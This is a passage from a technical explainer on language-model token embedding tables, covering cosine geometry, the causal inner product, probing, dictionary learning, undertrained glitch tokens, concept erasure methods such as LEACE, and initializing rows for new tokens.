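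Some tokens, which statisticians call hubs, also appear in far more lists than others. The hubs that Guha found mostly belong to real word families, such as the variants of "cat", but a component that all vectors share can also produce hubs unrelated to word families. In GPT-2 small, rows scaled to length 1 have an average component of 0.52 along the shared direction. A token with a component of 0.7 would have an average cosine of 0.36 with the rest of the vocabulary. Since the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.054, this token would have an average advantage of 1.7 standard deviations in the other tokens' rankings, regardless of its meaning.

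Ranking neighbors by distance instead of cosine creates other hubs. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, but a vector of length 0 is 1 away from both. If all other rows had length 1, a row of length 0 would be the nearest neighbor of every token whose cosine with each other token is below 0.5. The average cosine with the nearest neighbor in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.34, so this would probably apply to most of its vocabulary.

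Subtracting the average row from all rows of the token table removes their shared component, and in GPT-2 we can do this without changing its predictions. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, so if we add the average row to every position vector, the inputs to the first layer stay the same. GPT-2 uses the token table again at the output, where the subtraction shifts all logits by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. However, the mean cosine between rows falls from 0.27 to about zero. The value of 0.27, and the effective dimension of 13 that follows from it, therefore describe only one of many equivalent ways to store GPT-2.

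Robinson, Dey and Chiang found that many tokens have irregular neighborhoods, so even after this correction, a fixed cutoff such as "cosine above 0.3" may not select comparable groups for different tokens.

### Cosines depend on the coordinates

A similar freedom affects the scale of the coordinates. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the vectors for "cat" and "dogs" are perpendicular, so we can use them as axes. "Cats" is then (4.8, 1.4), and the hidden state is (0.96, 0.28). Now multiply the second coordinate of every token by 10 and divide that of the hidden state by 10. "Cats" becomes (4.8, 14), the hidden state becomes (0.96, 0.028), and the logit of "cats" is still 5.0. The other three logits don't change either, but the neighbors of "cats" do:

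| Token | Cosine with "cats" before | Cosine with "cats" after |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| dogs | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| dog | 0.00 | 0.94 |

If we multiply every output vector by any invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the transposed inverse of A, the dot products between hidden states and output vectors stay the same (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*). The training loss depends on the vectors only through these dot products, so it doesn't determine the cosines between the tokens' output vectors.

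Actual models have less freedom than this argument allows. Most scale the final hidden state to a standard length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. If the output table is separate from the input table, doubling one of its columns and halving the corresponding number leaves all predictions unchanged, but no such adjustment can offset a general matrix A. Input vectors have even less freedom, because every layer rescales its input by its length, and only changes such as rotations preserve the relative lengths. Training also begins with random vectors that have the same variance in every coordinate. These restrictions may help explain the observation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that ordinary cosines capture some meaning in Llama 2 although the training objective doesn't fix them.

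Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask researchers to specify which changes of coordinates their claims should survive. For the readings in this section, their analysis gives the following:

| Reading | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Other invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a row | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine, and neighbors by cosine | Same | Same | Changes |
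| Rank of the table | Same | Same | Same |
| Prediction of a refitted linear probe | Same | Same | Same |

The last row applies only if the probe is trained without a penalty on large weights. Such penalties are common, and they make the result depend on the coordinates again.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely and independently. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once.

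To find one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word from the vocabulary tells us nothing about a separable concept's value. If we learn that a word is French, for example, we know no more than before about whether it refers to a woman. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the table, which means rescaling it until the rows vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. If we multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix, C changes in a way that exactly cancels the effect, so the problem with "cats" and "dogs" disappears.

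Among the four tokens, the step from "cat" to "cats" is (−1, 1), and the step from "dog" to "dogs" is (1, 1). The ordinary cosine between these steps is 0, which would suggest that the table has no common direction for plurals. Because the rows have a variance of 12.5 in the first coordinate and only 0.25 in the second, the causal inner product gives the steps a cosine of 0.96. But whitening also lowers the cosine between "cat" and "cats" from 0.96 to −0.02. Park and colleagues intend their product for steps between tokens, and it would work poorly for finding neighbors.

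The covariance formula also involves a choice. Park and colleagues prove that a family of inner products with d free parameters satisfies their conditions, but they have no principle for picking one. They set all the parameters to 1 and report evidence from Llama 2 7B that the resulting inner product respects the structure of meaning.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. They repeated a later Gemma 2B experiment in which Park's group had found perpendicular directions in hierarchies such as animals and mammals. They found the same pattern for categories filled with random objects, for a table of random vectors, and for joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions. If a table has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the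 rows exactly perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy passes the test. With more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make the rows approximately perpendicular, with errors of about 1/√d.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a partial answer. In Gemma 2B, the step from a category to its subcategory was nearly perpendicular to the category's vector, with or without whitening. Shuffling the parent categories gave a clearly different result, so the pattern doesn't hold for just any two vectors. If two unrelated vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first. But a category's vector comes from the tokens below it, so a real parent shares tokens with its child, while a shuffled one usually doesn't. Parent and child categories filled with random objects would share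 tokens in the same way, so the shuffled baseline doesn't rule out the explanation of Golechha and colleagues.

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether whitening by the output table's covariance helps carry concepts from one language to another. In 17 models, the table's own directions had no advantage over random directions with the same variances. The causal inner product removes an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but a right angle under it is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent.

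### How a probe can fit chance

A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate plus a constant, and predicts a token's label from the weighted sum of its coordinates. With thousands of weights, it can fit labels that mean nothing. When embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any 4,097 tokens however we label them, provided the vectors have no exact linear relations of the kind described earlier. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that it still succeeds half the time for 8,194 tokens with random labels. Accuracy on the training tokens means little, so researchers test probes on tokens not used in training.

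Even this isn't always enough, because near-duplicates among the training tokens can inflate the result, as they did in Itzhak and Levy's first spelling test. Trying many properties can also cause errors. With 1,000 test tokens, accuracy on a random label typically deviates from 50% by 1.6 percentage points, and the best of 100 random labels would score about 54%.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorize. They assigned each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict it, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe relies on information in the vectors rather than on memorization. They worked with hidden states, where the same word occurs in both training and test sentences. In an embedding table, each token has only one row, so a separate random label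 for every token would make the control too easy to pass. A better control gives one random label to a whole word family, so that "run", "Run" and "runs" share it. If the probe predicts this label for unseen members of the family, some of its success on the real task may also come from recognizing related tokens.

Control tasks don't detect when two properties are correlated in the language itself. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could learn to respond to the male direction too, because this would improve its accuracy. They avoid the problem by comparing pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "roi". A test set in which half of the French words refer to women would also show whether the probe relies on the male direction.

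### From a readable property to one the model uses

High accuracy shows that a property can be read from the vectors, but the model itself may never use that information. For example, the embeddings that Itzhak and Levy trained to encode spelling didn't help their model predict text.

Overlap also makes a probe's weights differ from the property's direction. Suppose each vector is a sum of two properties in varying strengths, with directions p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with p gives the first property's strength plus interference of 0.6 times the second's. The probe w = (1, −0.75) removes this interference because its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with q. It gives the first property's strength exactly, but it points 37 degrees away from p. Adding w to a vector would raise the first property's strength by 1.56 and lower the second's by 0.94.

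Yao and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of coordinates. If we double one coordinate of every embedding, a property direction's entry for that coordinate also doubles, while a probe's weight on it must halve to give the same readings. The direction and the probe are both lists of d numbers, so software can compute a cosine between them, but the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues criticize several studies for treating the two as the same kind of object.

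To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change it in the vectors and see how the model's output changes. Zhou and colleagues did this by removing the number waves from GPT-2 XL, which ruined its addition. Since any large change may do damage, a good comparison is an equally large change in a random direction. If removing a direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the property or may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

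### When a sum has only one solution

Dictionary learning looks for these properties without labeled examples. It takes a set of vectors and produces a collection of directions, called the dictionary, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Arora and colleagues used it to split the vector for "tie" into the word's senses.

Even if we know the correct dictionary, overlap can make a vector's sum ambiguous. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the dictionary, and suppose the vector is a sum of k of them. We can always recover the right directions if

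k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

For μ = 0.1, the right side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers at most five properties.

Suppose the largest weight in the sum has size c. The dot product of its direction with the vector is at least c − (k − 1)μc in size, because each of the other k − 1 properties can cancel at most μc. A direction that isn't in the sum has a dot product of at most kμc in size. If the first value is larger, the direction with the largest dot product must belong to the sum, and rearranging this inequality gives the condition above. A program can record that direction, subtract the combination of recorded directions that best fits the vector, and repeat the search on the remainder, where the same argument applies.

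With six properties, recovery can fail completely. In ten dimensions, the eleven vectors of a regular simplex have pairwise cosines of −0.1 and add up to zero, so the sum of any six equals minus the sum of the other five. A program that picks the sum with the fewest terms would return the five absent properties, with negative weights.

This guarantee covers few properties when the dictionary is large. If there are many more directions than dimensions, the Welch bound keeps μ above roughly 1/√d, so at a width of 4,096 the guarantee covers only about 32 properties even with the best arrangement. For 50,000 random directions at that width, μ is about 0.097 and the guarantee covers five properties, compared with two at GPT-2 small's width. If the dictionary contains directions for neighboring months with a cosine of 0.87, the guarantee covers only one.

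Typical sums are much easier to recover than the worst case, in which all the overlaps are as large as possible and push in the same direction. With random overlaps, the estimate in the section on superposition gives a limit of 47 active properties at a width of 4,096 with 50,000 directions, about nine times the guaranteed number. Programs that subtract each property they find can do better. Overlaps between correlated properties cancel less, so the real limit probably lies in between and depends on which properties occur together.

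### Learning the dictionary

In practice, we have to learn the dictionary from the vectors. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes the usual tool for this in language models, the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a vector into a long list of weights, most of them zero, and a decoder, which multiplies each weight by a learned direction and adds up the results. The decoder's directions are the dictionary. The inputs, which the paper calls embeddings, are hidden states.

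*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that training balances the reconstruction error against the sparsity of the weights. Allowing more active directions lowers the error but makes each sum harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues point out that without the sparsity term, we could mix the directions arbitrarily and adjust the weights to get the same sums. The sparsity term removes most of this freedom but doesn't generally leave only one solution. The reconstruction error also depends on the scale of the coordinates, so a rescaled copy of the same table can produce a different dictionary.

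Embedding tables have the additional problem of limited data, because a table has only V rows, while researchers can collect billions of hidden states. A dictionary with V directions can simply contain every row, so each token needs only one direction and the reconstruction error is zero, but we learn nothing. A useful dictionary must therefore be much smaller than the vocabulary.

A low reconstruction error also needs to be compared with the error for random vectors. If the directions and word vectors were all random, the five best directions from a dictionary the size of Arora and colleagues' would still account for about a fifth of each vector's squared length. With 50,000 random directions at a width of 4,096, the best five would account for only about 2%, so a good fit with few directions is much stronger evidence in wide tables.

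Another check is to compare dictionaries from several training runs, and Arora and colleagues' dictionary largely passed it. Larger dictionaries for hidden states are less stable. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders with 131,000 directions, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different starting values, shared only about 30% of their directions. The directions that change from run to run may still be useful descriptions, but we can't treat any one dictionary as the model's list of properties. This percentage may not apply to token tables.

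*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies an older method, singular value decomposition, to the output tables of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method finds perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states and shows which tokens score highest along each direction. Many of these groups of tokens have a recognizable topic and reflect what the training data contained. Apart from ties, different runs give the same directions. But there are at most d directions and they must be perpendicular, so the method can't separate properties that overlap.

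### Finding undertrained tokens

Embedding tables are much more reliable evidence of whether a token occurred in training. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, often from different text. A username that appears in thousands of forum posts can therefore become a single token but be almost absent from the model's training data.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made such tokens famous in early 2023. While studying clusters in GPT-J's embedding table, they kept finding strange strings near the center of all the vectors, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models often produced something else. The pair listed 141 of these "glitch tokens". In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira found that many of these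 tokens never occur in a 9-billion-token sample of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this discovery into an automatic test based on the difference between input and output gradients described earlier. In a separate input table, unused rows stay short or shrink through weight decay, so Land and Bartolo look for short rows. In a tied table, unused rows drift in a common direction, so Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens that are certainly unused and look for other rows with a high cosine to this average. Length would be a poor guide in such models, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found that many of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

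Known unused tokens are easy to find, because many vocabularies contain reserved entries or bytes that never occur in valid text. Developers can also add some. *MUTANT* (2025) describes doing this in billion-parameter models to compare two tokenizers for Indian languages.

Land and Bartolo tested the candidates by asking each model to repeat them, using prompts that give ordinary tokens a high probability. They counted a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, the indicators tracked the number of times a token occurred in that data, over a range of ten orders of magnitude. Testing every token confirmed 191 undertrained tokens, and testing only the 2% with the most suspicious vectors found 175 of them.

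Their results for related models support the explanation that a mismatch between tokenizer and training data is to blame:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 |
| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which were trained on the same text as their tokenizer, have the fewest. OLMo uses this tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many.

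### Near-zero rows in current models

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 open-weight model repositories for input embedding rows with a length below one millionth, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. None of the 101 models with tied embeddings had such rows, but 67 of the 190 with separate input and output tables did, including Llama 3.1 8B.

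The lengths can even record the training schedule. If an unused row starts with length r₀, weight decay multiplies it at every step t by 1 − η_tλ, where η_t is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. After T steps, its length is

r_T = r₀ (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

For OLMoE-1B-7B, whose schedule is public, this predicts lengths of a few trillionths. The model has 251 near-zero rows, and 250 of them have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. None of the tokens for these 251 rows occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training data, while every token that did occur has a row of length at least 0.11.

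The sample is less than a ten-thousandth of the 5.13 trillion tokens used in training, so it can't show that the tokens were completely absent. The narrow range of lengths is better evidence of their absence. At OLMoE's width of 2,048, the lengths of random starting vectors typically differ from their average by about 1.6%, and 250 of them should span a range of about 9%. The observed range is 8%, so it is unlikely that gradients affected some of the rows and not others.

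Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input rows across models, and 92% of them had output rows at least 0.3 times the median length. These models can therefore have a usable output vector for a token whose input vector is close to zero. Near-zero input rows can disrupt further training in models that replace some or all of their attention with gated recurrent layers. A single such row can increase the gradient by more than 30 orders of magnitude, and common training software then sets the gradients of the whole batch to zero. In one run on Telugu text, this happened in about 20% of steps.

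Vectors don't reveal every token that a model handles badly. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task on 17.17% of tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 problem tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Most of this difference probably comes from the tests, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters.

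### What gpt-oss disclosed about its training data

In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models but not their training data. The model card mentions trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Finke (2025) looked for more information in the lengths of the embedding rows.

About 936 of the 201,088 tokens form a separate group with lengths near 2, whereas the longest English rows have lengths above 200. The group consists of reserved tokens and certain single bytes, which suggests these tokens never occurred in training. A fixed threshold of one millionth would have missed them, so a search for unused tokens should compare each row with the rest of its table.

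The longest rows included those for common words and words typical of code and reasoning, such as " code" and " accordingly". Among non-English tokens, the longest rows included those for phrases from Chinese adult and gambling websites. Finke had no firm explanation for why these rows were so long, and length alone doesn't show that a token occurred in training. So Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models four times each to translate them and name their language.

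The models translated some of the phrases correctly every time and never recognized others. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate. A correct answer is good evidence that the token occurred in training, because an input row that never received a gradient contains no information about the token's meaning. The same inference works for GPT-5, whose weights are secret but whose tokenizer is public. The models were more likely to recognize phrases with more GitHub search results (rank correlation 0.45). GitHub may therefore have been a source of training data, but phrases common there are probably also common elsewhere on the web.

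## Editing embeddings and its side effects

Anyone with a model's weights can overwrite a row in one of its token tables. How far the effect reaches depends on which table is edited.

### What a single row affects

In a model with separate input and output tables, changing the input row for " cat" has no effect on texts that don't contain this token, because the model never looks up that row. In texts that do contain it, the edit changes the hidden state at the token's position and can change the hidden states at all later positions.

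Adding δ to the output row for " cat" adds δ · h to that token's logit at every position of every text, where h is the last hidden state. No other logit changes directly, but the softmax changes all the other probabilities because the total must stay at 1. If " cat" has a probability of 1% and its logit rises by 2, its probability becomes about 7%, and each of the others shrinks by about 6% of its value, so their ratios to each other stay the same.

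Editing a token's output row thus changes only that token's logit, but it can do so in many contexts. For example, the smallest change to the row for " cat" that raises its logit by 2 for a particular hidden state is a vector in the direction of that hidden state. For another hidden state of the same length that has a cosine of 0.3 with the first, the logit rises by 0.6, which makes " cat" 1.8 times as likely relative to the other tokens. The more similar the model's hidden states are in direction, the more the edit affects other contexts. Its effects also accumulate in generated text, because each generated token becomes part of the input for later ones.

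Changing a tied row affects both how the model represents the token at the input and the logit it gives the token at the output. If we double the row for " cat" to make the token's properties stand out more at the input, we also double its logit in every context.

### Removing a direction from a row

An edit to one row can't be confined to one property. Adding δ to a row changes its reading on every property direction v by δ · v, which is zero only if δ and v are perpendicular. To remove a direction u of length 1 from a vector x, we subtract x's component along it:

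x′ = x − (x · u)u

The reading on another direction v then becomes

x′ · v = x · v − (x · u)(u · v)

Suppose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and the model has 20,000 other property directions, all random. The dot product of two such unit vectors is typically about 1/64 in size, so the edit changes each of the other readings by about 1/64 of the amount removed. But the squares of these changes add up to about 20,000/4,096 times the square of the amount removed, or nearly five times.

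This total overstates the damage, because summing over 20,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions counts the same movement almost five times. If x is the sum of 50 equally strong properties, removing one moves x by only about a seventh of its length. Most of the change is also harmless or even useful, because the property along u was causing interference of this size in the other readings, and removing the property removes that interference.

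The larger side effects come from related properties. In the previous section's example, two properties had the directions p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8). If both are present with a strength of 1, their sum is (1.6, 0.8), and its reading on p is 1.6 because q contributes 0.6. Removing p subtracts 1.6p and leaves (0, 0.8), which has a reading of 0.64 on q, whereas q alone would give 1.

### When later layers ignore a change

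If a layer treats a property as present when its reading is above 0.5, a change of 1/64 does not affect the result unless the reading was already very close to 0.5. The changes can matter more if a layer adds up many readings. With random overlaps, 100 changes of 1/64 partly cancel and add up to about 0.16. If they all have the same sign, they add up to about 1.6, which is more than the amount removed. The signs can match when the layer combines properties related to the one we removed, such as several that are typical of French words.

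Layers also rescale their inputs to a standard length. If the removed property accounted for 10% of the vector's squared length, rescaling strengthens all the other readings by about 5%. Removing a direction from the whole table changes the readings of many tokens in a French text in the same way, so averaging over positions doesn't cancel the changes.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing properties from vectors, also tested the removal of a random subspace with fewer than 20 dimensions from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B (width 4,096), the loss stayed at 0.69 bits per byte of text. In Pythia 160M (width 768), it rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The difference is plausible because 17 random dimensions contain on average 0.4% of a vector's squared length at the larger width and 2% at the smaller one. Models evidently tolerate small changes in random directions, even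 at every layer, but the properties people want to remove rarely lie in random directions.

### Removing gender from word vectors

The best-known attempt to remove a property from a whole embedding table targeted gender stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The title is one of the analogies that vector arithmetic produced.

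"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" computed a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". It removed this direction from words that are neutral by definition, such as "nurse", but kept it in words such as "queen". It then adjusted the gendered pairs so that every neutral word was equally close to both members of a pair. Crowd workers' ratings indicated less bias afterwards, and the vectors still did well on standard benchmarks.

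Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which two neutral words are close because they share a gender association. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its association with "softball" to gender.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of this indirect information survives. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by the original measure, leaving out words such as "mother", and sorted them into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The removal lowered its accuracy only from 98.3% to 88.9%.

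The formula for removing a direction explains why. The dot product of two edited vectors is

x′ · y′ = x · y − (x · u)(y · u)

Suppose the embeddings of "nurse" and "receptionist" each have length 1 and a component of 0.2 along the gender direction, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Removing these components lowers their dot product by only 0.04 and leaves their cosine similarity at 0.48. The words keep their old neighbors, which still reveal the gender association.

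Some of the remaining clustering may reflect topic rather than gender. The most male-biased words include "rookie", "teammates" and "training_camp", so the clusters may partly separate sports from other subjects. Removing that information would make the vectors worse at representing sports. But Gonen and Goldberg are mainly concerned that a program, such as one that screens résumés, could use such words as a substitute for gender, and it could do this whatever the reason for the clusters.

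### Repeated projection

If removing one direction isn't enough, we can search for more. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender bias from word vectors, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with a new classifier each time. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

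They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But the number of rounds also depends on which direction the method removes. In the example with p and q, the probe that detects only the first property is w = (1, −0.75), which doesn't point in the same direction as p. Removing w's direction from p leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 60% as long as p. A second classifier can detect this remainder, although the remainder now points in the same direction as q.

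For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, it is better to remove the difference between the two groups' average vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection of this kind protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the repeated method. The single projection also changed fewer nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words. But the repeated method did better on one standard test of gender associations.

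### What LEACE removes

Removing the difference between the averages can still take too much from other properties, as it did with q. The method that gives *LEACE* its name, least-squares concept erasure, avoids this by choosing the amount to subtract more carefully. Let m be the difference between the two groups' average vectors, μ the average of all vectors, and C their covariance matrix. For two groups, the paper's general formula reduces to

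x′ = x − m · (mᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)) / (mᵀC⁻¹m)

The fraction measures how far x is from the average in the property, after correcting for overlap with other properties. If the strengths of p and q vary independently, the fraction gives the same corrected reading as the probe w, apart from scale and a constant. The table compares the three methods in this example.

| Method | Remaining variation in the first property | Remaining variation in the second |
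|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction of w | 60% | 100% |
| Remove the direction of p | 0% | 80% |
| LEACE | 0% | 100% |

LEACE multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector so that both groups have the same average. Of all edits of this form that equalize the averages, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering direction does the same as LEACE if the vectors average to zero and their coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. GPT-2's token table is far from meeting these conditions.

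### What LEACE guarantees

After the edit, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one that always gives the same prediction. This is true for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The two groups have the same average vector, so a linear predictor's average output is the same for both. With a convex loss, replacing each output with that average never increases the average loss, so using the differences between individual vectors doesn't help.

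The four tokens from the first section show how much this leaves open. If we use LEACE to remove the difference between singular and plural, the second coordinate becomes 3.5 for every token:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (4, 3.5) |
| cats | (3, 4) | (3, 3.5) |
| dog | (−4, 3) | (−4, 3.5) |
| dogs | (−3, 4) | (−3, 3.5) |

Both groups now average (0, 3.5), but the first coordinate is still 4 or −4 for singular nouns and 3 or −3 for plurals. A nonlinear classifier can use its absolute value to classify all four correctly. Even a linear rule with a cutoff, "singular if the first coordinate is above 3.5", is right for three of the four. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how often a score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other.

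The guarantee also applies only to the set of vectors as a whole. Given only the two cat tokens, a linear classifier can still separate singular from plural perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that gender may still be detectable among the nurses in a dataset even when it can't be detected across everyone in it.

*LEACE* describes a test on short biographies in which this may have happened. A linear classifier predicted people's professions from vectors computed by BERT, an older language model. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognized men's and women's professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158.

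If we count each token in the table once when computing the two averages, the guarantee applies to the vocabulary as a list. It may not hold for running text, where common tokens count far more and the averages may differ again.

### Erasing a property from a language model

Even if a linear classifier could no longer detect the property, a language model could still use it. As long as two tokens have different input vectors, the model's nonlinear layers can treat one as singular and the other as plural. *LEACE* therefore erases part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, starting with the first and recomputing the averages after each edit.

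The erasure raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the erased directions. An older method that does not correct for correlated properties raised the loss to 3.24, and much of that increase was therefore unintended damage.

LEACE may cause such damage too. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting every token from its frequency alone. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should still do at least that well. The layers probably received combinations of values that never occurred in training, so the increase probably overstates how much Pythia relies on parts of speech.

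### Starting vectors for new tokens

Developers who want a model to handle another language more efficiently often add tokens to its vocabulary. Each new token needs a row in both the input and output embedding tables before training can continue, and a badly chosen output row can disrupt the model's existing predictions.

A component shared by all output rows normally has no effect on the probabilities, but a new row with small random numbers lacks it. Suppose the component contributes −30 to every existing token's logit in some context. The new token's logit is near 0, so it is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely as an existing token that would otherwise have the same logit. The model would write the new token almost every time.

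Setting a new token's output row to the average of all existing output rows avoids this. The new token's logit is then the average of the old logits, and e raised to that average is never more than the average of e raised to each old logit. The new token's probability is therefore at most 1/V, where V is the old vocabulary size. Adding 25,600 such tokens to a vocabulary of 131,072 reduces the old tokens' probabilities by at most 16%.

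Starting new tokens at the average protects the old predictions but contains no information about the new tokens. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), which uses this method for Amharic and Tigrinya, notes that all new tokens begin with the same vector and diverge only through training. The widely used Hugging Face software adds a little random noise to the average by default.

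*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods of choosing starting vectors for 25,600 Hindi tokens in a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model with separate input and output embedding tables. The table shows the loss on Hindi text for some of these methods.

| Starting vectors | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all old rows | 13.35 | 5.53 |
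| Average of old rows in Hindi script | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Predicted by a small neural network | 12.20 | 3.66 |
| Weighted average of similar Hindi-script tokens (FOCUS) | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Average of the token's old pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| The same, with input rows rescaled | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| The same, with input and output rows rescaled | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Input rows rescaled, output pieces weighted by length | 7.26 | 2.72 |

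The first value is consistent with the limit above. A probability of at most 1/131,072 means a loss of at least 11.8 for each new token, and Hindi text now contains many new tokens.

The most successful methods set each new token's row to the average of the rows for the pieces into which the old tokenizer split it. These averages are too short, since the average of four perpendicular vectors of equal length is half as long as each vector. Rescaling the input rows to the typical length of Hindi tokens' rows helped slightly. When the output rows were rescaled too, the initial loss more than doubled, probably because some new tokens' logits became far too high. Training removed most of this increase within 50 steps, so the initial loss predicted the later loss poorly.

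The best method reached a loss in 50 steps that took about 321 steps when starting from the average of all rows. After 500 steps, the model scored 57.0% on a Hindi knowledge test, compared with 32.0% for the default start. By 3,500 steps, the gap had narrowed to 6.4 points. After about 50 billion tokens of training, the extended model scored 63.8% and the original 63.6%. The main benefit was that the new tokenizer used 36% fewer tokens for the same Hindi text. Joshi and colleagues tested only one language and one model, and the differences among the best few methods are too small to rank them reliably.

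### Moving a model to another tokenizer

In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) expanded the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter Liquid AI model from about 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. They kept the old tokenizer's merges and added new ones, so every new token consists of old tokens. This let them copy 63,151 embedding rows unchanged and compute the other 61,866 as averages of old rows. The model has tied embeddings, so each average serves as both an input and an output row.

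Before any further training, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9. Its score on code fell from 30.9 to 20.8, although the new tokenizer splits code into almost as many tokens as the old one. Competition from the new output rows may be one reason. Suppose an old token has a logit of 20, and 1,000 new tokens each combine it with another piece that has a logit of 4. Each new token then has a logit of 12, the average of the two. It is only 0.03% as likely as the old token, but the 1,000 new tokens together are a third as likely.

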